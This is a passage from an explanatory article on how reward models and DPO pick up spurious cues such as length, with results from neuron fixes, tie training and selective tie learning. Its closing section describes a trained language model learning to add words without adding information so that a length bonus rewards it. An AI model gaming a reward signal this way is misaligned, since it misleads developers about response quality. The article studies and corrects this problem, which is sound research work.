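The correction by Huang and colleagues reversed the bias of FsfairX, which became much better at Hard pairs than Easy ones. Fixing the neurons avoided such trade-offs mainly by changing very little. The change was also small in the paper's opening example, where FsfairX originally scored a long answer about autumn leaves that invents a hormone just above a short correct one. Fixing the neurons put the short answer ahead, but only raised its predicted chance of being preferred from 49.6 to 51.6 per cent.

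The effect on language models was more encouraging. Shinoda and colleagues used the GRM reward model to choose training examples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Fixing the neurons raised the win rate from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent, and from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent after adjusting for length. The length penalty gave a higher adjusted rate, 44.5 per cent, but lowered the unadjusted rate to 40.2 per cent. When they trained Gemma 2 9B instead, fixing the neurons in GRM slightly lowered the unadjusted rate.

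These results can't be used to rank the methods, because Sun and colleagues corrected one cue and Shinoda and colleagues corrected five, on different reward models. Reweighting the preference data by susceptibilities, as described earlier, changed RM-Bench scores more than either method did, but with a similar trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs.

### Training on ties

A developer can leave out the reward model and still get the same biases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the annotators' choices directly, using the change in a response's log-probability, multiplied by β, as its reward. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how this training picks up secondary signals. They assume a simplified model in which the difference in reward between two responses is

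m = β (w_c · d_c + w_s · d_s)

Here d_c is the difference between the responses in core features, which determine the preference, and d_s is the difference in spurious features. The w's are the weights that training has added.

A reward model can learn to give weight to a spurious feature in two ways. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, as when they tend to be longer. Even if the average difference is zero, the feature may vary with a core feature from pair to pair, and the model may then rely partly on it instead of the core feature. Both depend on the distribution of the comparisons, so collecting more from the same distribution doesn't help, as with "ambiance".

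Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and labelling either one as the winner at random. If each response wins half the time, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a difference of m. This loss is 0.69 when m is zero and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the two rewards together. Because the core features are equal, it can do so only by reducing the weight on the spurious ones. The researchers prove that ties reduce this weight under their simplified model and a further stability assumption.

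In another experiment, a small Llama model had to choose between two hotels. In the training data, relevant features such as ratings were correlated with irrelevant ones such as street numbers. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, reports that the model trained with ordinary DPO did poorly when the researchers removed or reversed the correlation, and that tie training improved its choices.

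Hotels with listed ratings are easy to match for quality, but essays and pieces of medical advice are not. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers accepts that if annotators can judge only whether a response looks good after careful inspection, ties can't take a model beyond that standard. Ties can still reduce the weight the model gives to what looks good at a glance.

The effect of tied pairs also depends on how the training handles them. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance in translation and summarisation. They avoided this drop by using versions of the preference formula that assign ties their own probability. Their ties weren't designed to differ in a particular spurious feature, so the result doesn't contradict the hotel experiment, but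 it does suggest caution about adding many tied pairs.

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues try to get the same benefit from fewer ties. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both responses the same reward, so the researchers rank ties either by an influence score adapted from Koh and Liang or by the size of m, which takes much less computation. They report that both methods reduced reliance about as much as random selection did with more ties.

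### When length is evidence of quality

All these corrections require someone to decide which features shouldn't count. For length, that decision depends on the prompt. A longer answer to "What is the capital of France?" is rarely better, but a longer explanation of a medical diagnosis may include risks that a short one omits.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which others are listed. For example, length may add nothing if the list includes the number of relevant facts in a response, but it counts as relevant if the list omits that number, because length then stands in for it. Annotators can't always settle whether a feature is spurious because, as Ng and colleagues note, a spurious feature that influences every annotator is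 indistinguishable from one that they are right to value.

Suppose the longer response is better in 60 per cent of pairs, odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favour. If the content of a particular pair independently gives odds of 3 to 1 for the shorter response, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for the shorter. If a reward model used length this way, length would change which response it preferred only in close cases, and the model would score ordinary comparisons more accurately than if it ignored length.

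A reward model may give longer responses a bonus because the longer response was more often the better one in its training data. Those responses were written before anyone rewarded length. Once a language model has learned to add words without adding information, the longer response may be better only half the time, and the bonus then produces scoring errors. A developer can check for this by having people compare long and short responses from the newly trained model.
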